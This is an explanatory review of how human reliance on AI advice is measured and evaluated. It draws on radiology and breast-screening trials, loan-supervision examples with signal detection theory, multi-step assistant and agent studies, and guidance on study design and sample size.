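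This mistake alone would not make assistance harmful, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction is no worse off. The harm comes from treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray the radiologist has read. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who has noticed a shadow puts the probability at 60%. The AI's estimate is 30%. Because that is above 10%, she may take it as further support and raise her estimate. But the AI's 30% already takes the shadow into account, so she should probably lower her estimate. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of error when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%. On average, they raised their own estimates when combining the information correctly would have lowered them.

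Assigning cases to either the radiologist or the AI makes sense because, in most cases, one of them working alone did better than the radiologist with the AI. When the AI was confident that a disease was absent, its predictions helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing its predictions. AI assistance also slowed radiologists by about 4%.

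The researchers then calculated the best assignment for airspace opacity, or cloudiness in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. If missing the condition costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If missing it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases and judge most of those without the AI. The most accurate assignment led to fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone and saved about $5 per patient.

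However, no radiologist has worked under this assignment. The figures come from people who received a mixture of cases, and someone who knew that the AI had kept the clear ones might read the rest differently. The calculation also treats one condition at a time. If a radiologist has to examine the same X-ray for other conditions anyway, assigning one of them to the AI saves little. The recommendation also depends on radiologists continuing to make the two mistakes. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would do best if she saw the AI's prediction in every case she judged, so better training could overturn the conclusion.

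### Sorting and alerts in breast screening

Large screening studies have tested combinations of assigning and assisting with real patients. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly allocated about 106,000 women either to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In another study, PRAIM, two radiologists still read every woman's mammograms.

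| | MASAI | PRAIM, AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Who read the mammogram? | One radiologist if the AI's risk score was 1 to 9, two if it was 10 | Two radiologists, at least one of them with the AI viewer |
| What did the AI show before the reading? | The risk score | A "normal" tag on 59% of mammograms |
| What did it show afterwards? | Marks on suspicious areas, for scores of 8 to 10 | An alert, if the radiologist had cleared a mammogram that the AI found highly suspicious |
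| How often did radiologists act on its strongest warnings? | They recalled 39% of the women flagged as extra high risk | They accepted 48% of the alerts they saw |

In both studies, radiologists knew something about the AI's opinion before they looked at the images, so their first reading was not an unaided answer. They learned more about that opinion after forming a view. Neither study therefore fits the one-step or the two-step flow.

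In MASAI the early influence was deliberate. The designers wanted radiologists to be less inclined to recall a woman if they knew the AI had rated her mammogram low-risk, and more inclined if it had rated it high-risk. A radiologist who clears a faint shadow on a low-risk mammogram and recalls a woman with a similar shadow on a high-risk one may thus be relying on the AI appropriately both times.

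Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, while doing 44% fewer readings. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI support and 765 without. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings in women whom the screening had cleared, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support did not make results much worse, and it showed that.

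Based on the rates, the AI group had about 82 interval cancers, so screening found 338 of roughly 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 73.8% in the other group. Some of this improvement may matter less than it seems, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next round. The other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have caused harm.

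The trial compares two complete ways of working, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the sorting, the risk scores or the marks. It also does not show what a second radiologist would have concluded from the mammograms that only one person read. An interim analysis suggests that a second reader would have found little more in most of them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, found one cancer for every 14 mammograms with the highest score, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and about one for every 5,000 with a lower score.

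Radiologists were told to recall every woman whom the AI flagged as extra high risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. At the interim analysis, they had recalled 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Clearing the other 301 (61%) may have been under-reliance, but it was the right decision if very few of these women had cancer. Nobody examined them further at the time, so a missed cancer would be found only through a later diagnosis.

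PRAIM's alerts pose the same problem more clearly, because each followed a radiologist's definite first answer. The AI classified 3,959 mammograms in its group as highly suspicious, but radiologists saw an alert on only 2,233, mostly because they had already marked the others as suspicious. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues conclude that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some.

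The 48% acceptance rate is a switch rate for one kind of disagreement, in which the radiologist has cleared a woman and the AI flags a possible cancer. Calculating RAIR requires knowing how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected pointed to a real cancer, which is unknown. If 20 did, radiologists accepted about 91% of the alerts that pointed to a real cancer (204 of 224), but if 200 did, they accepted only about half. The researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

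In other studies, such as ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result, which gave a complete set of independent answers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a high AI score sent a mammogram to a meeting for discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a much smaller gain than the 29% in MASAI.

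Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI may have done better because of its software or because radiologists saw the AI's information while reading. The second explanation would weaken Agarwal and colleagues' case for having radiologists and AI work separately. But no trial has compared hiding and showing the same AI's output in screening, so these results can't settle the question. The tasks also differed. MASAI's radiologists mostly received reassurance about low-risk women and a few strong warnings, whereas the chest radiologists received a probability for every patient, including many in the middle range that made their performance worse.

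### Supervising the AI's decisions

In supervision, the AI decides and the person relies on it by letting the decision stand. Two measures describe how well this works: the share of the AI's errors that the person stops, and the share of its right decisions that the person overturns. Suppose the bank's AI has improved and now gets 950 of 1,000 loan decisions right. Three supervisors, Finn, Gita and Hugo, each review all 1,000. Overturning a decision changes an approval to a rejection, or a rejection to an approval.

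| | Finn | Gita | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions stopped | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Right decisions overturned | 95 of 950 (10%) | 10 of 950 (1%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Agreement rate | 86.5% | 97% | 88.5% |
| Right after supervision | 89.5% | 96% | 87.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Bias (c) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Finn stops twice as many errors as Gita, yet he lowers the bank's accuracy from 95% to 89.5% while she raises it to 96%. He corrects 40 mistakes but makes 95 new ones, because right decisions are 19 times as common as wrong ones. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, interventions help overall only if more than half of them change a wrong decision. Two thirds of Gita's interventions do so, compared with fewer than a third of Finn's.

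The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to react. In this theory, every decision gives the supervisor some impression that something is wrong. The impression varies in strength but is stronger on average for wrong decisions, and the supervisor intervenes whenever it passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and right decisions. (In screening, the same word means the share of cancers found.) Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means more reluctance to intervene.

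Both follow from the two shares. Let H be the share of wrong decisions stopped, F the share of right decisions overturned, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

For Finn, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Gita's d′ is almost the same, so she is about as good as Finn at recognising the AI's errors, but she requires stronger evidence before she overturns a decision. Hugo stops no more errors than Gita and overturns as many right decisions as Finn, because he is worse at telling the AI's errors from its right decisions. Finn needs to know how rarely the AI is wrong, whereas Hugo would need better information about the files or training in the kinds of error the AI makes.

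The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Finn leaves 10 of the AI's errors standing and adds 95 of his own by intervening needlessly, while Gita leaves 30 and adds 10. If an intervention only sent the file to a colleague for a second look, a needless one would waste a little time, but a missed error would still lose the bank a loan. Finn's habits are better than Gita's once a missed error does more than 4.25 times as much harm as a needless intervention.

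PRAIM is a real example, because the "normal" tag was in effect a decision to clear the woman unless a radiologist objected. In the AI group, 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged mammograms (5%) still went to a meeting for discussion. These led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 94 needless recalls for every cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5% lower. Whether the supervision was worthwhile depends on how one weighs finding one cancer against 94 needless recalls and the time of two radiologists.

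The share of the AI's errors that radiologists caught is unknown, because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed would appear only later. How carefully they read the images is also unclear. The median reading time in the AI viewer was 16 seconds for tagged mammograms and 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert. Normal images are quicker to read anyway, but the tag may also have made radiologists less thorough. A supervision record doesn't distinguish decisions that someone checked and approved from decisions that nobody examined.

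### Agreement on selected cases

Agreement rates are especially misleading when the cases a person sees have already been selected. In MASAI's interim results, for example, radiologists agreed with the AI on 98.8% of mammograms scored 9 or below, if we treat that score as advice to clear the woman. They agreed on 38.6% of mammograms flagged as extra-high-risk, if we treat the flag as advice to recall her. The same radiologists used the same AI in both groups, so neither figure describes their general attitude to it.

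Selection can also lower agreement while improving supervision. Suppose Finn no longer reviews all 1,000 loan decisions but only the 100 for which the AI's confidence is lowest, and that these include 30 of its 50 errors. If he still stops 80% of the wrong decisions he sees and overturns 10% of the right ones, he stops 24 errors and overturns 7 right decisions. His agreement rate falls from 86.5% to 69%, although his habits have not changed. The bank's accuracy rises from 89.5% to 96.7%, mainly because he no longer overturns right decisions among the other 900. The real gain would probably be smaller, since files that are hard for the AI may well be hard for Finn too.

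A low rate of intervention is just as ambiguous. Catalan prison officials reportedly change 3.2% of RisCanvi's ratings, which means they agree with 96.8%. If about 3% of the ratings are wrong and those are the ones they change, the officials are excellent supervisors. If 20% are wrong, they miss most of the errors.

Like the agreement rate, the share of errors stopped needs careful reading, because it depends on which errors are counted. Of the AI's 50 errors, 30 reach Finn and he stops 24. That is 80% of the errors he sees but only 48% of all the AI's errors. The 20 errors he never sees are among the 900 decisions the AI was sure about, and the bank will find them only if someone also checks a random sample of those decisions.

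## How is reliance measured when the exchange has many steps?

The measures described so far compare one decision with one piece of advice. Suppose the bank instead gives Clara a chat assistant and asks her for a written assessment of each applicant. She has the assistant summarise the file, asks it whether the applicant's income looks stable, asks for reasons to approve the loan, and then edits the draft it produces. The assistant could have influenced her at any of these steps, but the bank receives only the finished assessment.

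### Why measures for single answers break down

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* explains that agreement and switch rates fit such exchanges badly, partly because the advice comes in pieces. Clara might accept the assistant's view that the income is stable but still refuse the loan it recommends. An agreement rate would count this as a rejection, although part of her reasoning came from the assistant. If the summary left out a missed payment, that omission would also have influenced her before she saw any recommendation.

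The person also shapes the advice through the questions they ask. Clara, who asks what speaks for the loan, will read mostly favourable arguments, while a colleague who asks about the risks will read mostly unfavourable ones. They may reach opposite conclusions even if they are equally inclined to believe the assistant.

The finished product may have no single right answer either, since two good assessments can stress different facts. The same paper suggests judging reliance by outcomes, so that over-reliance means relying on the model and not achieving the desired result. This definition works for questions with quick, clear results. In lending, if Clara used the assistant to make a well-reasoned loan and the applicant later lost their job, that would count as over-reliance.

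Treating every message as a separate decision can overstate the amount of evidence. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that consecutive turns in a conversation depend on each other, so they usually carry less information than the same number of independent turns. If 20 officers send 30 messages each, the bank has 600 messages but only 20 people, and one early misunderstanding may affect all the messages that follow it.

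### Checking a claim in three parts

One approach is to divide the task into steps that each have a right answer. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) did this with 233 online participants, who used extracts from Wikipedia to judge whether ten claims were true or false. Each claim combined three factual statements. For example, one claim stated that a certain agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. An AI based on language models split each claim into its three statements, found documents for each, judged the statements and combined the results. Its final advice was right on seven of the ten claims.

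All four groups, of 54 to 62 people each, used a two-step flow. They differed in how they reached the initial answer and what they saw with the advice:

- The control group judged the whole claim at once and then saw only the AI's final advice.
- The second group also judged the whole claim at once, but then saw the AI's answers on the three parts as well.
- The stepwise group judged each part before seeing the AI's final advice and its answers on the parts.
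- The fourth group did the same and also rated how useful each document was.

The table gives the results. The two rows that separate right from wrong advice are averages of the accuracy figures He and colleagues report for each claim.

| | Control | AI's steps shown | Stepwise | Stepwise with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, all ten claims | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Final accuracy when the advice was right | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
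| Final accuracy when the advice was wrong | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| RAIR | 60% | 54% | 48% | 52% |
| RSR | 73% | 47% | 65% | 46% |

He et al. conclude that the stepwise flow can help when the final advice is misleading. The stepwise group did better than the control group on two of the three claims with wrong advice. On a claim about an insect species, 26% of the stepwise group ended up right, compared with 9% of the control group, and on a claim about a group of American settlers, 63% did, compared with 59%. But on a claim about a luxury train company, only 15% of the stepwise group were right, compared with 33% of the control group. Averaged over the three claims, the two groups resisted wrong advice equally well. The stepwise flow had a clearer advantage over the flow used by the second group, which saw the AI's reasoning without first working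 through the parts and accepted the most wrong advice.

The stepwise flow helped on two claims, both false, and did worst on a true one. Averages across all ten claims show the same pattern. Accuracy on the five true claims was 75% in the control group and 63% in the stepwise group, while on the five false ones it was 66% and 69%. Splitting a claim may simply make people more likely to reject it, because a claim is true only if all its parts are, and each part gives them another chance to find fault. Participants in the two stepwise groups judged 73% of the parts correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get all three parts of a claim right only 39% of the time (0.73³). The stepwise flow's largest loss when the advice was right fits this explanation. It came on a true claim with one part that the documents could not settle, where accuracy was 50% in the stepwise group and 80%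 in the control group.

He and colleagues call the 73% "appropriate reliance" at the intermediate steps. The name is confusing because participants judged the parts before seeing any of the AI's answers. The score measures how well they used the documents the AI had found, so it is closer to unaided accuracy than to reliance. Measuring reliance at each step would also require participants to answer each part again after seeing the AI's answer.

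The score for answers on the parts did predict final results. When the researchers split the two stepwise groups in half by this score, the higher half reached a final accuracy of 70% and a RAIR of 59%, compared with 58% and 41% for the lower half. RSR was almost the same in both. He and colleagues infer that the stepwise flow works for people who consider the steps carefully. However, the higher half only matched the whole control group, whose better half would presumably have done better still. Asking people to rate the documents raised their mental load without making their answers more careful, and they had the lowest accuracy of the four groups.

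### Evidence without a recommendation

In another approach, "evaluative AI", the system presents competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each, instead of making a recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed it in 2023. If Clara suspects that an applicant will default, the system might list a missed payment as evidence for that hypothesis and a secure job as evidence against it. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), this should improve calibration because people have no single answer to follow or ignore. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) want several such systems, drawing on different sources, to argue with one another about the hypotheses.

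Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates how strongly each fact supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log (how common the fact is if the hypothesis is true ÷ how common it is if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose 30% of borrowers who default have missed a payment before, compared with 10% of those who repay. The ratio is 3, so its logarithm is positive and a missed payment is evidence for default. If 40% of those who default have a secure job, compared with 80% of those who repay, the ratio is one half, so its logarithm is negative and a secure job is evidence against default. If the facts are independent and both outcomes were equally likely to begin with, adding up the logarithms gives the system's prediction. People can therefore partly reconstruct a recommendation that the system doesn't show.

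In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and a third could see the evidence for and against all three price ranges.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every price range |
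|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Matched the AI's prediction when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Average error (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The third group made the best judgements and took no longer than the others. Its members' answers matched correct predictions 22 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points in the group that saw the prediction. Le and colleagues describe this as a large fall in over-reliance with a small rise in under-reliance. But two of the three groups never saw a prediction, so they could not accept or reject one. Their figures show only how often their answers matched a hidden prediction. The experiment also had no group without AI to show how often people's answers would have matched the predictions anyway.

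People can still be misled when the prediction is hidden. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price when the right answer was high. In a follow-up study, all the participants who saw evidence on every price range chose medium. This looks like over-reliance on evidence, although the participants had received no recommendation.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, later had people estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group received no help. The other four received a recommendation, evidence for and against, both the recommendation and the evidence, or evidence that appeared only when they clicked a button for the pros or one for the cons. The version with buttons, which is closest to Miller's proposal, did not significantly improve decisions, and people made little use of the evidence.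 With only four estimates per person, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The clicks provide useful data that a fixed display cannot. An officer who suspects default and opens only the evidence for it is looking for confirmation, whatever she decides afterwards. But a click does not show that she read the evidence, and an officer who clicks nothing may be careless or rightly sure of her answer.

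Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, avoid the hidden prediction by comparing people's answers only with the truth. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, the method that separated Finn's and Gita's skill at supervising from their readiness to intervene. Here the threshold is how much evidence people need before they answer that a theme is present.

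Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In the three groups that saw recommendations, the threshold was 0.19 to 0.34 units lower than in the group without AI. In the group that explored evidence without a recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, because recommendations changed the kind of mistakes people made without changing how many. Calling it a bias assumes that the unaided threshold was the right one. That threshold was 1.16, where zero means no leaning either way, so people working alone were very reluctant to see a theme, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, as it did for Finn and Gita.

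Researchers can still measure a switch rate when the system recommends no decision, if it argues in a known direction. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an assistant, and decided again. The assistant argued that the budget was too high but recommended no decision, and the researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following its advice. They separately measured how far confidence in the experts had fallen, on a scale from 0 to 100. This second measure can show that the assistant partly persuaded people who didn't change their decision, which a switch rate misses.

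### Talking to an assistant, then working alone

An assistant can also affect what people can do after they stop using it. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* using Othello, a board game won by the player with more discs on the 64-square board at the end. One group of 111 people finished a game with a chat assistant available, then finished two similar games alone. Another 100 people finished all three without AI. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move and told it to act as a coach, but it could reveal the move to anyone who asked.

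The researchers labelled each message by what the person was doing. "Thinking aloud" meant stating some reasoning, as in "If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three". A "solution request" meant asking for the move itself. For each person, the researchers then calculated the share of messages with each label and correlated it with the person's final number of discs.

| Share of messages | Correlation with discs in the assisted game | Correlation with discs in the later games alone |
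|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Solution requests | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People who asked the assistant for moves did better with its help but worse alone. One sent five messages, "where?!" and then "now?" four times, and won the assisted game with 33 discs but averaged 24 alone. Another player explained why a square looked attractive, and the assistant's reply revealed that the player had not realised diagonals count. This player won the assisted game with 41 discs and averaged 36 alone.

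The first player relied on the assistant appropriately by the definitions used for single answers. The assistant knew the best moves, so it gave little wrong advice, and the player won by following it. A measure based on right and wrong advice could not have detected the weak play that followed.

The assistant did not harm later play on average. People who used it finished the assisted game with 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without AI, but the two groups differed by only a quarter of a disc in later games. Assistant users still rated their success in those later games higher than the group without AI did. Assistant users who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished with 1.8 more discs than the group without AI.

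These results don't show that thinking aloud improves later play, because people chose how to talk to the assistant, and more attentive players may both explain themselves and learn faster. Li and colleagues checked for this using each player's first move, made before the assistant was available, their confidence in that move and their rating of their own skill. The correlation held, but these measures barely predicted later scores even among people without AI, so they are a weak test of prior ability. An earlier study of 139 Connect Four players also linked thinking aloud to playing better alone.

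The "thinking aloud" label also covers different kinds of behaviour. Messages like "I'm thinking c8, is that any good?" were much more likely than other thinking-aloud messages to get a direct answer. When the researchers rewrote real messages as requests for the next move, keeping the board and the earlier conversation the same, the assistant revealed the move more often. This confirms that people's wording partly determines the advice they receive, so an analyst cannot treat the advice as independent of what they wrote.

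### Handing actions to an agent

Some assistants carry out actions as well as discuss them. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students performed 16 tasks on a website, such as editing a profile, creating a post or deleting a user. One group had only the ordinary pages and buttons. A second could also ask an AI agent to do any task, and a third had the same choice but was told to use the agent as much as possible.

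| Average per task | Ordinary site | Free choice | Told to use the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 10.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Pages opened | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Seconds | 48 | 52 | 47 |

The agent saved clicks but no measurable time. The researchers used the number of messages to the agent as a sign of reliance, and expected people to send fewer for risky operations. They found no clear relationship between risk and the number of messages. People sent 0.39 messages per task for deleting, the most destructive operation, and 0.25 for updating. About half of the variation in the number of messages came from stable differences between people, so whether people delegated a task or did it themselves seems to have depended more on the person than on the kind of task.

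Dizon and colleagues call this count coarse. One message such as "delete this user" can replace many searches and clicks, so a person who sends few messages may have handed over most of the work, while someone who sends many may be questioning the agent at every step. The count also leaves out whether people checked the results, and a cautious person might let the agent make a risky deletion and then check it. Practice may also have hidden an effect of risk, because all participants did the tasks in the same order.

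### Comparing the candidate measures

Software developers work with AI in both ways, by discussing code and by having the AI write it. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of reliance in this setting. They recorded the screens and keystrokes of 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research found that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group.

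Their own measure estimates how many steps the AI saved:

offloading score = (steps needed without AI − steps actually taken) ÷ steps needed without AI

If Clara wrote an assessment in 12 steps and would have needed 20 alone, her score would be 0.4. The average score was 0.45 under time pressure and 0.31 without it, a significant difference. The share of the final code that came from the AI was 15% under time pressure and 5% without it, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Both groups reported almost the same mental effort. These results make the score promising, but one comparison of 40 people isn't enough to establish that it is a better measure than the AI's share of the code.

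The score also depends on a language model's estimate of how an average developer would have done each step without AI. An expert and a beginner who used a tool in the same way would therefore get the same score. As in studies that record no initial answer, nobody observed what each person would have done without AI, here for a whole sequence of work rather than one decision.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
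|---|---|---|
| Acceptance at each step | Where the person adopted, changed or rejected the AI's output | Influence from how the AI divided the task, and the greater importance of some steps |
| Requests for whole solutions | How much of the thinking the person tried to hand over | Whether the person already had an answer or checked the one they got |
| Edits, or the share of AI output kept | How much of the wording or code survived | Ideas the person adopted in their own words |
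| Steps saved | How the work was divided over the whole task | Whether the AI's work was right, and what this particular person could have done alone |
| Later unaided performance | What the person can do without the AI | Whether the assisted work was good, and how skilled the person was before |

Measuring how often people accept the AI's output at each step is closest to the older measures. Padmakumar and colleagues labelled what developers did with the AI's output. Under time pressure, developers reused it directly in 26% of interactions and rejected it in 16%. Without time pressure, they reused it directly in 12% and rejected it in 23%. These figures show that working habits changed, but not whether the developers rejected the right outputs.

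Edits are easy to count, but the count can be a misleading measure of reliance. Suppose Clara checks every figure in the assistant's draft against the file and keeps 90% of the draft. Ben rewrites every sentence but copies an income figure that the assistant got wrong. Measured by edits, Clara relied on the assistant far more than Ben did, but only Ben passed on its error.

Later performance also needs careful interpretation. The developers answered ten questions about their own code after finishing, and those with higher offloading scores gave slightly worse answers (a correlation of −0.15). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded a cluster of about 30% of the developers, who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code, but removing the people who least fit a pattern is bound to strengthen it. Several of the excluded developers reported using AI for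 features they did not know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model. If Clara used the assistant this way to learn how to assess self-employed applicants, she would appear highly reliant on it during the weeks when she was learning to manage without it.

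## How should an evaluation of reliance be designed?

Suppose Clara's bank plans to put the AI's prediction at the top of every loan file and wants to know beforehand how its officers will use it. A two-step experiment would measure how often they switch to the AI's answer, but on the job they won't give their own answer before seeing the prediction. Experiments that compared the two flows have had conflicting results on whether answering first makes people accept more wrong advice or less, so the bank can't assume that a two-step result applies to a one-step product.

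Spillner and colleagues recommend testing any design in the workflow planned for real use. They see the two-step flow mainly as a way to learn where people's judgement adds something to the AI's, and suggest that a one-step flow may suit the finished product better. That suggestion rests largely on their own experiment, in which over-reliance rose when people answered first, but their advice about testing holds whichever flow is better.

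### Both flows and a group without AI

If the bank has the resources, it should run both flows. It could randomly assign officers to three groups and give them all the same old files, with as much time per file as they have at work. The one-step group sees the prediction with the file. The two-step group answers, sees the prediction and answers again. The third group works without AI, and when its officers finish, the bank asks them, without advance notice, to reconsider a sample of their files. The bank also runs the AI on every file and stores the predictions.

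| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| One-step answers and answers without AI | How the planned product changes decisions |
| One-step answers and final two-step answers | What difference answering first makes |
| Initial two-step answers and answers without AI | Whether expecting advice, or having seen it on earlier files, changes how people judge alone |
| Initial and final two-step answers | Switch rate, RAIR and RSR |
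| First and second answers without AI | Roughly how many answers change just because people look again |
| Each group's answers and the stored predictions | Whether people with the AI do better than the AI alone |

The bank should make the comparisons separately for files with right and wrong predictions.

The third comparison, between officers without AI and the two-step group's initial answers, is easy to overlook. If officers without AI get 70% of files right but the two-step group's initial answers are right on only 66%, the two-step group may be answering carelessly because they know advice is coming. If their initial answers are right on 74%, they have probably learned something from the earlier predictions, as seems to have happened in Green and Chen's experiment. In either case, RAIR and RSR would not measure the effect of the advice on officers' ordinary unaided judgement.

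A design with three groups requires many officers. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a design that needs fewer participants. Each clinician judged four cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random, so every clinician supplied an unaided decision. However, clinicians may carry over something they learned from advice on earlier cases. Researchers can check for this by looking at the clinicians whose unaided case came first, though that leaves only about a quarter of the unaided decisions.

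The bank should also test its own officers and AI. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novice participants and seven simulated the AI. A simulated AI's errors may be easier or harder to notice than a real system's. If the product will show officers only selected files, the test should select files the same way.

### How many cases are enough?

Clara kept her right answer on 9 of the 12 files where only she was right, for an RSR of 75%. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%, so her underlying rate could be slightly below 50% or close to perfect. The interval for her RAIR, 11 of 22, runs from 28% to 72%.

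It takes about 72 informative cases to narrow the interval for an RSR of 75% to about 10 percentage points either way. Only 12 files in 100 are informative in this sense, so Clara would have to judge 600 files. If the AI improved until it was wrong on only 5 files in 100, and Clara alone was still right on three fifths of those, only 3 files in 100 would be informative and she would have to judge 2,400.

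The bank will therefore have to pool officers, but several answers from one officer contain less information than the same number from different officers. An officer who resists wrong advice once will probably resist it again, so her twelfth answer adds less than her first. A common approximation is

effective number of cases = total cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of cases per person and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike one person's answers are than answers from different people. A value of 0 means they are no more alike, and 1 means that each person always responds in the same way.

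Suppose 20 officers each supply 12 informative cases. Those 240 cases carry about as much information as 114 independent cases if ρ is 0.1, but only 44 if ρ is 0.4. The sepsis study allowed for this range of ρ when choosing its sample size. If 80 officers supplied three cases each, the 240 cases would be equivalent to 133 independent ones even with a ρ of 0.4. Adding people is therefore usually better than giving the same people more cases.

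The correction is small when each person answers only a few questions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) needed about 200 answers per condition and planned to get them from 100 people answering two questions each. If ρ were 0.3, those answers would be equivalent to about 154 independent ones.

The same file can appear in many decisions, just as the same officer can. The bank should draw different files for different officers from a large pool, so that its results don't depend on a few shared errors, as those of the experiment on students' prospects did. The analysis can then give each person and each file a separate baseline, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did for 3,840 decisions by 240 people. If the effect of the flow might also differ from file to file, the model should include that variation.

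Simulation is a good way to choose the sample size. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a model to data from a pilot study of 57 people and used it to simulate experiments with 100 to 500 participants. With 300 participants, the chance of detecting the expected effects on switching was above 80%.

Researchers should also report how small a difference their study could reliably detect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of 3.7 percentage points between pooled groups, or 5.9 points between two single conditions. It treats smaller differences as limits on how large an effect could be, not as evidence that there is none. For decisions with wrong advice, the detectable differences would be roughly twice as large, because these made up only a quarter of all decisions.

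With few cases, people can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right on 7 of 10 cases. A person who follows 7 of its 10 recommendations, chosen at random, has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI. If 50 such people took part, about nine would appear to achieve complementary performance without being able to tell good advice from bad. Even with 100 cases, someone who follows a random 95% of the advice from an AI that is right 60% of the time has a 31.4% chance of beating it.

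### Adding errors on purpose

Experimenters often raise the AI's error rate above its real level to get more informative cases. In the student data that Spillner and colleagues used, simple models were right more than 95% of the time, so 15 cases would have contained less than one error on average. The researchers instead set the number of errors at four, which lowered the AI's accuracy to 73%. People working alone had scored 70% in a preliminary test, close enough to the AI's accuracy that people and the AI could plausibly correct each other.

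The drawback is that participants used an AI that was wrong more than five times as often as a real one. People who notice many errors may start rejecting good advice too. The four errors were also random, whereas a real model tends to make errors on unusual cases, which may be hard for people as well.

A bank with a large archive can keep the errors realistic by picking files on which its AI really was wrong. It can then weight the results by how often the AI is right in normal use. Suppose half the predictions in the test are wrong, and officers accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If the AI is normally right 95% of the time, the expected agreement rate is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%.

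This calculation assumes that the extra errors did not change how officers behave. To check, the bank can give one more group advice with the AI's real error rate. That group will see too few errors for the bank to measure how it responds to wrong advice, but it will see plenty of right advice. If it accepts 90% of the right advice while the other officers accept 80%, the extra errors have made the other officers more suspicious.

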